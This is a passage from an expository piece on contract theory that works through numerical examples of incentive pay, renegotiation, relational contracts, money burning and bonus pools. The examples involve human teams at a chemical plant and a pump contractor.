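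For risk-neutral agents with limited liability, only the most extreme likelihood ratios matter. To cover every attitude to risk, Xia considers all the incentives a principal could create with payments between zero and some fixed cap. One measure costs the principal no more than another, whatever the agent's attitude to risk, if and only if it can create all the incentives the other can. This result assumes that working harder doesn't change the agent's attitude to risk.

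When the measures have to distinguish only two possibilities, such as high and low effort, this condition is the same as one that the statistician David Blackwell proposed in the 1950s. In Blackwell's sense, one measure is better than another if adding random noise to it can reproduce the other. The interim test is better than the final outcome in this sense. Suppose the owner declares a pretend disaster at random, with probability 0.0005 after a pass and 0.003 after a fail. Careful teams would then have a pretend disaster one year in a thousand and careless teams two years in a thousand, the same rates as for real disasters. Basing pay on the interim test therefore costs the owner no more than basing it on the final outcome, however much the team dislikes risk.

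### Reasons to prefer a vaguer measure

A team that earns a rent has no reason to want better evidence of its effort. *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance* (Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones, 2023) models an agent who chooses the performance measure before the principal offers a contract. He chooses one just vague enough that motivating him costs as much as his effort is worth. If the measure were useless, the principal wouldn't pay for effort at all. In the paper's simplest example, the agent's choice gives him the entire gain from high effort.

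At the plant, suppose a disaster would cost the owner 5,000*c*, so that careful work is worth 5*c* a year to her. If the team could design the interim test, it would choose one with a likelihood ratio of 0.8. Expected pay would then be 5*c*, and the owner would be no better off than with a careless team. The team would still work carefully, so the test's vagueness would hurt only the owner, which gives her good reason to choose the test herself.

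Precision can also hurt a principal who does choose the measure. *Vague by Design* (Ostrizek, 2022) studies a worker employed for two periods whose ability neither side knows. Effort makes more difference if he is able, and he learns about his ability from his evaluations. If he concludes that he isn't able, he needs a larger bonus to keep trying. This extra cost is greater than the saving from the smaller bonus he needs if he concludes that he is able.

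Suppose, in the running example, that half of all teams are talented and pass the test with probability 1 when they take care, while the rest pass with probability 0.6. Careless teams pass with probability 0.4 regardless of talent. Careful teams still pass with probability 0.8 on average, so a team that knows nothing about its talent has expected pay of 2*c*. If a careful team passes the test, it becomes more confident that it is talented, and next year's expected pay falls to about 1.89*c*. If it fails, it knows it isn't talented, and next year's expected pay rises to 3*c*. Next year's expected pay therefore averages about 2.11*c*, compared with 2*c* if the team had learned nothing.

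The best first-period evaluation in Ostrizek's model is imprecise because it sometimes denies the bonus to good work, though it never gives the bonus to poor work. A worker who misses out can blame the strict evaluation and keep some confidence in his ability. In the example, making the test harder, so that half the teams that would have passed now fail at random, reduces next year's average from 2.11*c* to about 2.01*c*. The likelihood ratio stays at 0.5, so a risk-neutral team costs no more this year. A risk-averse worker, like the one in the model, does cost more, so the principal must weigh that against the later saving. In the last period there is no later saving, so she uses the most precise evaluation available.

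This argument depends on the principal wanting to keep and motivate the worker whatever she learns about his ability. If the plant's owner could replace an untalented team, or give it work where talent matters less, she would benefit from knowing how talented it is, and the case for vagueness would be weaker. The worker must also have no other way to judge his ability, which seems more plausible for a new recruit than for inspectors who have spent years looking at welds.

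## Contracting on the outcome and renegotiating after the signal

No court can check the interim test, so the owner of the chemical plant has to leave it out of the contract, even though including it would cut her average payment from 999*c* to 2*c*. She can still write an enforceable contract on the final outcome, watch how the agent works, and then offer to replace the contract with one that is better for both of them. Hermalin and Katz showed that an unverifiable signal can be valuable when it arrives before this kind of renegotiation. The method is easiest to follow in a job where the outcome is a fairly good indicator of effort, which a year without an explosion is not.

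### Buying the agent out

Suppose the owner hires a contractor to install a pump. The pump will run for a year with probability 0.8 if he installs it carefully and 0.4 if he doesn't. A court can verify whether it ran for the year. The owner watches him work, so they both know how careful he was, but she can't prove it in court.

The contractor is risk-averse. His satisfaction is the square root of his pay in thousands of dollars, and careful work reduces it by 1. He could earn $4,000 elsewhere without effort, for a satisfaction of 2. If a court could verify that he worked carefully, a fixed wage of $9,000 would be enough to hire him, because √9 − 1 = 2.

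Without renegotiation, his pay has to depend on the pump. Let *g* be the satisfaction he gets from his pay if the pump runs, and *b* the satisfaction if it fails. He takes care only if

0.8*g* + 0.2*b* − 1 ≥ 0.4*g* + 0.6*b*,

which means that *g* must exceed *b* by at least 2.5. He accepts the job only if the left-hand side is at least 2. The cheapest contract that meets both conditions has *g* = 3.5 and *b* = 1, so he receives $12,250 if the pump runs and $1,000 if it fails. The owner pays $10,000 on average. The extra $1,000 compensates him for the risk that a carefully installed pump will fail anyway.

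Hermalin and Katz's method starts from the same contract:

1. The owner and the contractor sign the contract for $12,250 or $1,000.
2. He installs the pump, and she sees how careful he is.
3. Before anyone knows whether the pump will last, she offers him a fixed wage in place of the contract.
4. If he refuses, the original contract stays in force.

If he was careful, the old contract gives him an average satisfaction of 3, so he will accept $9,000 to give it up. The owner is glad to pay this because the contract would otherwise cost her $10,000 on average. If he was careless, the contract gives him an average satisfaction of 2, so she can buy it back for $4,000.

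When he decides how to work, he therefore expects $9,000 for careful work and $4,000 for careless work. After subtracting the burden of care, his satisfaction is 2 either way, so a few extra dollars would make him prefer careful work. The owner pays $9,000, the same as she would pay if his effort were verifiable.

The court only has to enforce the old contract if the two of them fail to agree, so it never has to judge his effort. The old contract also protects the contractor from an owner who pretends that he was careless. If she offered him $4,000 after careful work, he would refuse and keep a contract worth $9,000 to him.

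### Renegotiating without a signal

The result changes completely if the principal learns nothing about the agent's effort before renegotiating. Fudenberg and Tirole (1990) study this case in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*.

If the owner felt sure that the contractor had been careful, she would again offer him $9,000 to give up the risky contract. But he would foresee this offer, skip the careful work and take the money, which would leave him with a satisfaction of 3 instead of 2. So she can't be sure that he was careful. Fudenberg and Tirole conclude that no contract can make the agent choose high effort with certainty. In equilibrium, he works hard only some of the time.

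Because the contractor is sometimes careless, the original incentives survive renegotiation. The owner wants to give a careful contractor safer pay, but a careless one would accept the same offer, and she would pay him more than she needs to. If carelessness is common enough, this overpayment costs her more than she saves by removing the risk. The best contract therefore lets the contractor choose between a safe wage, which suits him if he was careless, and risky pay, which suits him if he was careful. For the pump, he chooses between a certain $4,000 and the original contract, which pays either $12,250 or $1,000.

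Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive the largest probability of high effort, *μ*, at which such a contract survives renegotiation. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of a good outcome under high and low effort, and *s* is the satisfaction from the safe wage, the condition is

*μ* / (1 − *μ*) = [*h*′(*s*) / (*h*′(*g*) − *h*′(*b*))] × [(*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))],

where *h*′ is the rate at which pay has to rise to give the agent a little more satisfaction. With square-root satisfaction, *h*′ is simply twice the level of satisfaction. For the pump, the right-hand side is (4/5) × 2.5 = 2, so the contractor is careful at most two times in three.

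The owner can raise this limit by paying him more than he needs to take the job. If she increases his satisfaction by 1 under every outcome, he can be careful three times in four. But her average payment for careful work then rises from $10,000 to $17,000, and the safe wage from $4,000 to $9,000. Fudenberg and Tirole find that a principal may leave the agent a rent in order to raise the limit, which she wouldn't do in their model if she could commit not to renegotiate.

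Fudenberg and Tirole's 1988 working paper shows that small differences in contractors' preferences, which the principal can't see, have the same effect as a contractor deciding at random whether to work. For example, some contractors might find careful work slightly more tedious than others, and each would then make a definite choice.

Long delays make this problem more likely. If an executive's decisions will take five years to show results, information about those results should affect his pay, but the firm has five years to renegotiate. In their working paper, Fudenberg and Tirole therefore predict that some executives' pay will not depend on how the firm performs after they retire, even when that performance is informative. They also predict that executives will have some choice over how risky their pay is. Their evidence is slight. They describe a "casual impression" that pay practices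 fit the theory, and note that 83 of the 100 largest US corporations had stock option plans in 1980, while only 14 had restricted stock plans, which limit when an executive can sell the shares.

Renegotiation also weakens the informativeness principle. In Yim (2000), *Renegotiation and Relative Performance Evaluation*, an informative signal can be useless if its quality is poor enough.

### A coin toss that deters renegotiation

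Courts generally refuse to enforce a clause that forbids renegotiation, which would otherwise be the obvious remedy. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) quotes a 1919 judgment by Justice Cardozo: "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." The paper proposes a contract that makes renegotiation too expensive for the principal to attempt.

After receiving an offer, the agent privately reports either that nothing has changed or that the principal has tried to renegotiate. If he reports an attempt, the original contract requires a fair coin toss that either improves or worsens its terms for him. Only he learns the result, and he then decides whether to accept the principal's offer.

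In the pump example, suppose heads raises the contractor's satisfaction by 0.9 whether or not the pump runs, and tails lowers it by 1. He won't make a false report, because the coin toss alone would leave him slightly worse off on average. Now suppose he has been careful and the owner offers him $9,000. He reports the offer. If the coin lands heads, he keeps the improved contract, which costs her about $16,200 on average. If it lands tails, he takes the $9,000. On average she pays about $12,600, compared with the $10,000 she would have paid without making an offer.

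The result of the coin toss has to stay secret while the offer is open, because an owner who knew the coin had landed tails could offer the careful contractor just $4,000. But if the court has to enforce the original contract, it needs to see both the report and the result of the toss. Attar and colleagues solve this with cryptographic tools that let someone lock in a message now and reveal it later. They provide a proof of concept as a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement on a blockchain.

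An earlier version of the paper, *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2025), introduced the idea and required the agent to consult the mechanism before answering an offer. That version relied on the legal doctrine of duress, which protects a party's ability to seek advice before signing a modified contract. In the 2026 version, nobody has to monitor when the agent communicates, because communicating at the right time is in his own interest.

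This mechanism ensures that the contractor takes care and has the owner pay $10,000, the best she could do if renegotiation were impossible. It doesn't use any signal about effort. An owner who can watch the contractor work does better without the coin toss, because renegotiation would then let her pay only $9,000.

### Sharing the gains from a settlement

So far the owner has made a final offer and kept the whole gain from removing the risk. In most negotiations both sides have some bargaining power, and this can stop the contract from working.

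Suppose the owner and the contractor always settle halfway between what the old contract is worth to the contractor and what it would cost the owner. After careful work, these amounts are $9,000 and $10,000, so he receives $9,500. After careless work, they are $4,000 and $5,500, so he receives $4,750. After subtracting the burden of care, his satisfaction is about 2.08 if he was careful and 2.18 if he wasn't, so he now prefers to be careless. This is because a carelessly installed pump is harder to predict, which leaves more risk to remove and gives him half of a larger gain.

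Hermalin and Katz claimed that the method also works when the parties share bargaining power, but their proof was wrong. Edlin and Hermalin explain that the proof omitted the check that the agent would still choose high effort given what he would receive after renegotiation. They repair the result by widening the gap between the two payments in the original contract.

The owner need only promise the contractor $12,500 if the pump runs and nothing if it fails. After careful work, this contract is worth $8,000 to the contractor and would cost the owner $10,000, so they settle on $9,000. After careless work, it is worth $2,000 to the contractor and would cost the owner $5,000, so they settle on $3,500. The contractor's satisfaction is 2 if he works carefully and about 1.87 if he doesn't, so he takes care and the owner again pays $9,000.

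The corrected proof assumes that the principal sees the action itself and that the agent has a limited number of actions to choose from. It also needs three conditions:

- Some outcome, or group of outcomes, must be more likely under the desired action than under any other.
- The settlement must leave neither side worse off than the old contract would.
- The settlement must rise by at least some fixed fraction of any increase in what the old contract would cost the principal, and it must never fall when the old contract becomes more valuable to the agent.

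Let *k* be that fraction, *w*₁ the payment after the outcomes that indicate the desired action, and *w*₂ the payment after the others. Let *p* − *q* be the increase in the probability of the first group when the agent switches to the desired action. The switch then raises his settlement by at least

*k*(*p* − *q*)(*w*₁ − *w*₂).

If this is larger than the difference between the certain wages that would compensate the agent for the desired action and for the easiest one, he has a reason to choose the desired action. The principal can always make it large enough by raising *w*₁ and lowering *w*₂ while keeping the settlement for the desired action constant. In the pump example, the certain wages are $9,000 and $4,000 and *k* is one half, so the proof guarantees that a gap of $25,000 is enough, though a gap of $12,500 already works.

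However, Edlin and Hermalin put no lower limit on pay. If the contractor can't receive less than zero, the method works for the pump only if he gets less than about 74% of the gain from settling. If he gets the whole gain, the cheapest contract that makes him careful costs the owner about $11,700, which is more than she would pay if they couldn't renegotiate.

A contractor with money of his own could solve this by buying the whole venture, doing the work, and selling it back before the outcome is known, as the agent does in the MIT notes. If a running pump is worth $50,000 to the owner and a failed one nothing, the contractor could buy the project for $31,000 and sell it back for $40,000 after careful work or $20,000 after careless work. He would need $31,000 up front, and would make $9,000 if he was careful and lose $11,000 if he wasn't.

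Edlin and Hermalin also give an example in which no payments induce effort, because effort affects the agent's ability to bargain. The better of two outcomes has probability ¾ if the agent works and ½ if he doesn't. His satisfaction is the logarithm of his pay, less 1 if he works. He takes the whole gain from renegotiation if he hasn't worked, but working leaves him so tired that the principal takes it all. Even with the payments most favourable to effort, working leaves him about 0.87 worse off. The contract could induce him to work if renegotiation were impossible. They don't claim that this kind of bargaining is realistic, only that the result needs some restriction on how the parties bargain.

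### Rare disasters

Now suppose the contractor looks after the storage tank, where care raises the probability of a year without disaster only from 0.998 to 0.999. His satisfaction after a good year must then exceed his satisfaction after a disaster by 1,000.

If his losses had no limit, the owner could set his satisfaction at 4 after a good year and −996 after a bad one. She would see him take care and buy him out for $9,000, so he would never pay the penalty. But his pay can't fall below zero, so his lowest possible satisfaction is 0, and a good year has to give him 1,000 to keep the same gap. Since his satisfaction is the square root of his pay in thousands of dollars, that requires a bonus of $1 billion.

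Renegotiation lowers the owner's average payment only slightly, from $999 million to the roughly $998 million it takes to buy out a careful contractor. The saving of about $1 million is the whole cost of the risk he would otherwise bear. Nearly all the rest is rent, which he won't give up because he already holds a contract worth $998 million to him.

The plant's inspection team is risk-neutral, so renegotiation saves nothing. The owner can see that the team worked carefully and still have to pay 999*c* to buy back its bonus contract. Changing the split of bargaining power wouldn't help, because there is no gain to divide.

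Renegotiation is much more useful when success is rare. In the earlier example, the employer had to promise her risk-averse researchers a million times *c* for a breakthrough, which cost her 2,000*c* on average. Researchers who have worked hard value this small chance of an enormous bonus at only 4*c*, so once she has seen them work hard, she can buy it back at that price. If they have been lazy, it is worth only *c* to them.

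| Job | Certain wage if a court could check effort | Average pay without renegotiation | Average pay if the owner sees effort and makes the final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing the pump, risk-averse contractor | $9,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Seeking a rare breakthrough, risk-averse researchers | *c* | 2,000*c* | 4*c* |
| Preventing a rare disaster, risk-averse team | *c* | 999,000*c* | 998,001*c* |
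| Preventing a rare disaster, risk-neutral team | *c* | 999*c* | 999*c* |

Even the breakthrough contract depends on a promise that the employer may be unable to keep. If the researchers doubt that she could pay a million times *c*, both the contract and the settlement are worth less to them.

Edlin and Hermalin recognise that very uninformative outcomes create difficulties even for agents who can pay. The gap between *w*₁ and *w*₂ becomes so large that smooth bargaining over it is less plausible. The lower payment may also be negative, which a court might treat as an invalid penalty. For the storage tank, if the contractor and owner split the gain equally, the proof's formula gives a gap of $10 million, so the owner would be asking a court to take millions from someone whose job normally pays $9,000.

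Edlin and Hermalin say that their correction vindicates Hermalin and Katz's intuition that the difference between observable and verifiable information may not matter much. That seems right for a job like the pump. But at the plant, an owner who can see effort perfectly would save 998*c* a year if she could also prove what she saw, because she would then pay only *c*.

### Signals that are only partly accurate

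The owner in these examples sees exactly how careful the agent was. Real signals are sometimes wrong, and the value of an imperfect signal depends on whether it helps her predict the final outcome.

Suppose the owner can't directly judge how carefully the contractor works, but both can see how well he has mounted the pump. A well-mounted pump runs for the year with probability 0.85, and a badly mounted one with probability 0.35. Careful work produces a good mounting nine times in ten, and careless work one time in ten. The pump's overall chance of running for the year is therefore 0.8 with careful work and 0.4 with careless work, as before. Once both have seen the mounting, knowing how carefully he worked doesn't help the contractor predict whether the pump will last.

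In this case, the original contract for $12,250 or $1,000 still works. The owner can buy it back for about $9,770 if the mounting is good and $3,520 if it is bad. Each settlement gives the contractor the same satisfaction, on average, as the old contract would have given him with that mounting, so he has the same reason to take care. The owner pays a careful contractor about $9,140 on average, slightly more than with a perfect signal because he still bears the risk of an unlucky mounting, but she avoids most of the extra $1,000. Under Hermalin and Katz's general condition, as given in the MIT notes, renegotiation led by the principal remains beneficial if the shared signal lets her predict the outcome as well as the agent can.

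A signal can track effort well and still fail this condition. Suppose the owner can't see the mounting but learns whether the contractor stayed late. Careful contractors stay late with probability 0.8 and careless ones with probability 0.4. Once we know how careful he was, his hours give us no further information about the pump.

If the owner expects the contractor to be careful, she will attribute an early departure to chance. The old contract is still worth $9,000 to a careful contractor, so she offers him $9,000 whether or not he stayed late. He can therefore be careless and collect the same amount. Fudenberg and Tirole's problem arises again, even though the owner now has a signal that distinguishes careful from careless work quite well.

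The signal can affect the owner's offer only if she has some doubt about his effort before seeing it. If she thinks he is careful two times in three, seeing him work late raises that estimate to 80%, and seeing him leave early lowers it to 40%. She would then offer him safer pay if he worked late and leave the contract unchanged if he left early. An imperfect signal like this can still be useful, and as it becomes more accurate, the owner gets closer to the result she would have with a perfect one. But she can never make sure that he is careful, because if she were certain of his care, she would ignore the signal.

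The interim test at the plant may well be a signal of this kind. The owner tries out the team's procedures, which is a good way to learn whether the team is careful. But if the result tells her nothing more about the tank once she knows the team's effort, a team she trusts could fail the test without lowering the price of its contract. This wouldn't matter if a court could check the test, because the contract could then deny the bonus to every team that failed. To make renegotiation respond to the signal, she would do better to inspect the condition of the tank, such as the thickness of its walls, though she would still have to pay the rent.

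### Option contracts

An option gives one party the right to buy something at a price agreed in advance. It can tie pay to quality that a court can't verify, because the court only has to check whether the buyer used the option. Suppose an engineer builds a machine that is worth $50,000 to a buyer if he builds it carefully and much less if he doesn't. If she has an option to buy it for $45,000, she will want to use it only if he was careful.

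She might also let the option lapse and bargain for a lower price. If the engineer could earn $40,000 by using a carefully built machine himself, splitting the gains from trade equally would still give him $45,000, so she gains nothing by waiting. If the machine were useful only to her, the same split would give him only $25,000, and he would have much less reason to build it well.

Edlin and Hermalin, in *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems*, call the first influence the threat-point effect, because careful work improves what the agent can fall back on if talks fail, and the second the holdup effect. Option contracts achieve the ideal result whenever the threat-point effect is stronger. Otherwise, that result is difficult and often impossible to achieve unless the parties can put a suitable signal in the contract.

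The inspection team has no comparable fallback. Its work makes the owner's tank safer, but if she refuses to pay, the team can't sell that safety to anyone else.

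## Making a discretionary bonus credible

The owner has promised the inspection team 2.5*c* if it passes the interim test. The team passes, and both sides know it. If she claims that it failed, she keeps the 2.5*c*, and no court can contradict her. A team that expects this has no reason to check the welds.

Employers often promise discretionary bonuses. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, mention investment banks, which can measure a trader's results every day but still leave much of his pay to a superior's judgement. Such a promise is believable if an employer who broke it would lose future cooperation worth more than the bonus. It is also believable if the employer has already given up the money, so that she would save nothing by falsely reporting poor performance.

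### Promises that reputation enforces

Suppose the owner and the team expect to work together indefinitely. Let *S* be what the owner gains each year from the team's continued cooperation, and let *δ* be the weight she puts on next year relative to this year. If she breaks her promise, she saves the bonus *b* today, but the team never trusts her again and she loses *S* in every later year. Those losses are worth *δS* + *δ*²*S* + …, so she keeps her promise only if

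*b* ≤ *δ* / (1 − *δ*) × *S*.

Economists call a promise that rests on this condition a relational contract. With *δ* = 0.9, the owner can credibly promise a bonus of up to nine times *S*. A bonus of 2.5*c* needs an *S* of at least 0.28*c*, and a bonus of 1,000*c* needs at least 111*c*. An effort-sensitive signal makes the promise easier to keep because it allows a smaller bonus.

*S* is the yearly value of the effort to the principal minus her average payment, assuming she gets no effort once trust is gone. The table applies the condition to several events from earlier sections.

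| Rewarded event | Bonus | Average payment | *S* needed if *δ* = 0.9 | Yearly value of effort needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim test passed | 2.5*c* | 2*c* | 0.28*c* | 2.28*c* |
| Three independent tests passed | 2.23*c* | 1.14*c* | 0.25*c* | 1.39*c* |
| Crack found | 10*c* | *c* | 1.11*c* | 2.11*c* |
| Rare breakthrough | 1,000*c* | 2*c* | 111*c* | 113*c* |
| No disaster | 1,000*c* | 999*c* | 111*c* | 1,110*c* |

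The last row matters only for disasters that nobody can prove, since a court would otherwise enforce the bonus. A bonus for the breakthrough costs the employer no more on average than one based on the interim test, but once in 500 years she must pay 1,000*c* when she could deny that the breakthrough happened. Her research team will believe she will pay only if its work is worth at least 113*c* a year to her.

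Baker and colleagues write the same condition with an interest rate *r*, so the bonus can't exceed *S*/*r*. In their model the worker can choose any level of effort, so a firm that can't credibly promise the ideal bonus may promise a smaller one. But a smaller bonus draws less effort, which lowers the profit that makes the promise credible. In their numerical example, the firm can credibly promise the ideal bonus at an interest rate of 5%, 89% of it at 7%, and no bonus at 10%.

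Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) suggests that an owner has little to gain from a more elaborate scheme, such as a bonus that grows with the team's record. According to the summary in Chen, Chen and Ho (2016), *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited*, Levin assumes that both sides are risk-neutral and see the same unverifiable signal. The best contract can then be the same in every period, with a high wage for good results and a low wage for the rest. Finer grades would add nothing, because the owner's temptation to break her promise depends on the gap between the highest and lowest wage, and paying only those two wages gives the strongest incentive for a given gap.

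A principal with several teams can also make one promise to all of them. Suppose one team's cooperation is worth 0.5*c* a year to her and another's only 0.1*c*. If she makes a separate promise to each, she can credibly promise the bonus of 2.5*c* only to the first. If both teams would stop trusting her as soon as she cheated either, she would risk losing 0.6*c* a year, which is enough to make both bonuses credible. Levin finds that collective promises may increase motivation compared with individual ones but make changes more difficult. At the plant, even a justified cut in one team's bonus could look like a breach to the other.

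### How enforceable measures affect the promise

The owner's gain from keeping her word depends on what she could do after breaking it. Suppose a disaster would cost her 5,000*c*, so careful work is worth 5*c* a year. An independent engineer offers to certify the interim test result for 0.2*c* so that a court could enforce the bonus. With the engineer, the owner pays 2.2*c* on average and gains 2.8*c*. With a discretionary bonus that the team trusts, she would gain 3*c*.

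But if she breaks her promise, she can now hire the engineer and carry on. Cheating costs her only 0.2*c* a year from then on, which supports a bonus of at most 1.8*c*. The team won't believe a promise of 2.5*c*, so she has to hire the engineer from the start. She would be better off if he were unavailable or charged more than 0.28*c*.

Thus a good enough verifiable measure can make a useful promise no longer credible, which is the best-known result of Baker and colleagues. The published version, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), adds that this can happen even to a promise that would have produced the ideal level of effort. The result assumes that a worker who no longer trusts the firm's word would still accept an enforceable contract. At the plant, the bonus for a year without disaster does not undermine the firm's promise, because at 999*c* a year it is a terrible alternative.

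A weak verifiable measure can have the opposite effect. Suppose a disaster would cost only 2,200*c*. The discretionary bonus then gives the owner an *S* of 0.2*c*, which is too small to make her promise credible. She also has a maintenance log that a court could check. The log is complete with probability 0.9 if the team is careful and 0.7 if it isn't. Paying on the log alone would cost 4.5*c* on average, more than careful work is worth. Suppose instead that she promises a bonus only when the log is complete and the team passes the test. If the two are independent given effort, the bonus is 2.27*c* and the average payment is 1.64*c*. *S* rises to 0.56*c*, which would support a bonus of up to 5.1*c*. The log makes the relationship more valuable without giving her a good alternative to it. Baker and colleagues give a similar numerical example, in which neither the promise nor the enforceable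 scheme works alone but the two are profitable together.

A discretionary bonus can also correct for flaws in the enforceable measure. At the plant, the owner could pay a fixed rate for each valve the team checks and top it up in weeks when the valves were hard to reach. Baker and colleagues show that if her reputation is too weak to make the largest top-ups credible, she should raise the fixed rate. The team then earns somewhat too much for easy valves, but the top-up for hard ones is smaller, so she has less to gain by withholding it.

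Baker and colleagues' main real-world case is Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment that paid its workers no base salary. About half of a worker's pay came from piece rates, and the other half from a year-end bonus that depended on a supervisor's rating of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. The bonuses totaled about twice the firm's net income after tax, so the firm was strongly tempted not to pay them. Baker and colleagues argue that the piece rates helped make the workers so productive that the firm wouldn't risk losing their trust. The case fits the theory, but one unusually successful company isn't enough evidence that the theory explains its success.

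### When reputation fails

If everyone knows that the plant will close in five years, the owner has no reason to pay the bonus in the fifth year, so the team won't take care that year. She then has no cooperation to lose by withholding the bonus in the fourth year, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year.

An uncertain closing date is less damaging. At an interest rate of 5%, the owner needs an *S* of only 0.125*c* to support the 2.5*c* bonus if the plant is sure to stay open, and 0.78*c* if it has a 20% chance of closing each year. A decline in the business also makes the bonus less credible, because it lowers *S*. Baker and colleagues interpret IBM's early retirement programmes and its retreat from lifetime employment as a result of lower expected profits, which gave the company less reason to honour its unwritten promises.

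In Baker and colleagues' model, high staff turnover doesn't matter, even if the firm hires a new worker every year, as long as each newcomer learns how it treated the others. That condition is hard to meet at the plant, because a newcomer who hears that last year's team got no bonus can't tell whether the team failed the test or the owner lied. If later teams have only an even chance of learning about a broken promise, the owner needs an *S* of 0.56*c* instead of 0.28*c*. Turnover among managers may be worse, because a manager who expects to leave next year can save money now by withholding the bonus and let her successor deal with the resentment.

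The team may also misjudge how much the owner values its cooperation. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) studies a principal who alone knows her alternatives. If she has the bargaining power, she wants to pretend that her alternatives are poor, so that the agent believes her promise of a large bonus, and then refuse to pay it. An owner secretly negotiating to sell the plant would have the same incentive.

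Finally, the threat to withdraw cooperation forever may not be believable. After a broken promise, both sides would gain by starting again, so an owner who expects to be forgiven has little to fear from breaking one. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this problem but leave it aside.

### Giving the money to a third party

The owner can avoid relying on reputation by committing to spend 2.5*c* every year whatever she decides about the test. The money goes to the team if she declares a pass and to a charity if she declares a fail, so a court only has to check that she paid one of them. As Bester and Münster explain, MacLeod proposed this solution in 2003, and economists call it money burning because money paid to the charity is lost to both the owner and the team.

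A careful team still receives 2*c* on average, and the charity receives 0.5*c*, so the owner pays 2.5*c* a year. She would pay 2*c* if a court could check the test, so making her verdict credible costs her an extra 0.5*c* a year.

With this arrangement, the owner pays the full bonus every year, so her cost depends only on how much effort raises the probability of the rewarded event. This changes which events are worth rewarding. Rewarding a breakthrough costs 2*c* on average under an enforceable contract, but here it would cost 1,000*c* every year, nearly all of it going to charity. The owner should also be more lenient when there are three independent interim tests, because requiring the team to pass all three costs her 2.23*c*, while requiring any two costs 1.84*c*. If a court could check the results, requiring all three would be cheaper, at 1.14*c* compared with 1.65*c* for any two.

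The owner can set aside less money for bonuses by giving her verdict less often. Lang (2023), in *Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations*, credits Fuchs with showing that a principal who evaluates an agent privately over several periods should announce one verdict at the end. Suppose the owner sets aside 4.17*c* every two years, and the team gets it only if it passes both yearly tests. That is just enough to make the team careful in both years, and it costs her 2.08*c* a year instead of 2.5*c*. But she has to keep the first result secret, because a team that knows it has failed can no longer earn the bonus and has no reason to be careful in the second year. This won't work at the plant, where both sides see the test results.

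A harder problem is that the owner and the team both lose when money goes to charity. After a failed test, they could agree to split the 2.5*c* equally instead. The team would then get 1.25*c* for failing, and being careful would raise its expected pay by only 0.5*c*, half the cost of the effort. The owner would also have a reason to say the team failed even when it passed, since that would save her 1.25*c*.

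Even without such a deal, the owner's honesty is only weakly assured, because she gains nothing by lying but loses nothing either. If she likes the team or wants to avoid an argument, she can pass it every year, and the team will soon stop taking care.

Third-party payments are also rare in practice. Bester and Münster credit Fuchs with an example from baseball, where some teams can fine their players but the money goes to charity. They argue that firing an agent is usually a cheaper way to keep evaluations honest, because the principal loses most by firing an agent who has in fact done well.

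### Sharing a bonus pool

If the owner has two inspection teams, each responsible for its own tank, the bonus money can stay inside the plant. Baldenius and Glover describe a bonus pool as a total that the principal commits to pay a group, so her judgement affects only each member's share.

Suppose the owner commits to a pool of 5*c*. If one team passes its test and the other fails, the team that passes gets the whole pool. Otherwise each team gets 2.5*c*. Whether the other team passes or fails, a team gets 2.5*c* more by passing than by failing, which is just enough to make care worthwhile. The owner again pays 2.5*c* per team, but the extra 0.5*c* now goes to the teams instead of a charity, so they would have no reason to join her in cancelling the arrangement.

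Adding teams makes the pool much cheaper per team. If the teams that pass share the pool equally, and all teams share it when none passes, the pool must hold about 2.08*c* per team with three teams and 2.02*c* with four. In a larger group, almost every failed team's share goes to teams that passed, so the owner rarely has to reward failure.

But the total never changes, so the teams have a strong reason to collude. If both of the original two teams are careless, each still receives 2.5*c* on average and saves *c* in effort. Suppose they can see each other's work, value next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's, and would go back to careful work for good if either broke the agreement. Breaking the agreement would then be worthwhile only if the pool exceeded 50*c*, ten times its original size.

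Each team also gains 2.5*c* if the other fails, the same amount it gains by passing itself. This gives it a reason to keep quiet about a faulty gauge on the other team's tank, or even to sabotage the tank. In a pool of four, a team gains only about 0.83*c* from any one other team's failure, so it has less reason to sabotage, but helping another team still costs it money.

Favouritism costs the owner nothing because she pays 5*c* either way. If she gave the whole pool to her favourite one year in five, regardless of the tests, both teams would have less reason to take care. She would need a pool of 6.25*c* to restore their incentives.

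### Delegating the verdict

The owner could also sign a contract that obliges her to pay according to the plant supervisor's written rating of who passed. A court can read the rating even if it can't check whether the rating was fair. If the supervisor is honest, the owner's average payment falls to 2*c*.

*Agency in Hierarchies* (Castro-Pires, 2023) studies a manager in this role. She doesn't pay the wages herself, so she gains nothing by denying a bonus. Her own pay must not depend on the rating she gives, or she would choose the rating that paid her most. She also benefits when the worker produces more, so she wants him to work as hard as possible, whatever that costs the firm. She therefore uses only the best-paid and worst-paid ratings, so a scale with two grades works as well as one with ten. Castro-Pires cites personnel data from several firms where managers gave most employees one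 of a few ratings, often just two.

From the principal's point of view, this manager is too generous when output is high and too strict when it is low. With several workers, the principal can require the manager to rank them instead of rating each one. Castro-Pires finds that a forced ranking works better when the manager has only a rough idea of how hard people worked. Individual ratings work better when she is well informed, because a ranking discards information about how well each person did. Neither method removes outright bias. At the plant, the owner may also control the supervisor's promotion, which would let her bring back the old temptation.

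### When the parties disagree about the result

The charity arrangement ignores the team's own opinion of how the test went. If both sides report a result, the owner needs to pay the charity only when she declares a fail and the team claims a pass. Suppose the team's opinion matches hers with probability *α*, whatever she saw. To stop her from denying a pass, the contract must charge her 2.5*c*/*α* for each such disagreement. Honest disagreements then cost her

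0.5*c* × (1 − *α*) / *α*

on average. If the team's opinion is no better than a coin toss, this is the full price of 0.5*c*. It falls to about 0.06*c* if they agree nine times in ten, and to zero if they always agree.

The team's pay depends only on the owner's report, so the team neither gains nor loses by lying. An angry team could claim a pass after every failure, or threaten to do so unless the owner paid it something. If their reports agree nine times in ten when both are honest, a disagreement costs her 2.78*c*. If the team always claimed a pass, she would therefore rather pay the 2.5*c* bonus every time, and the team could stop working.

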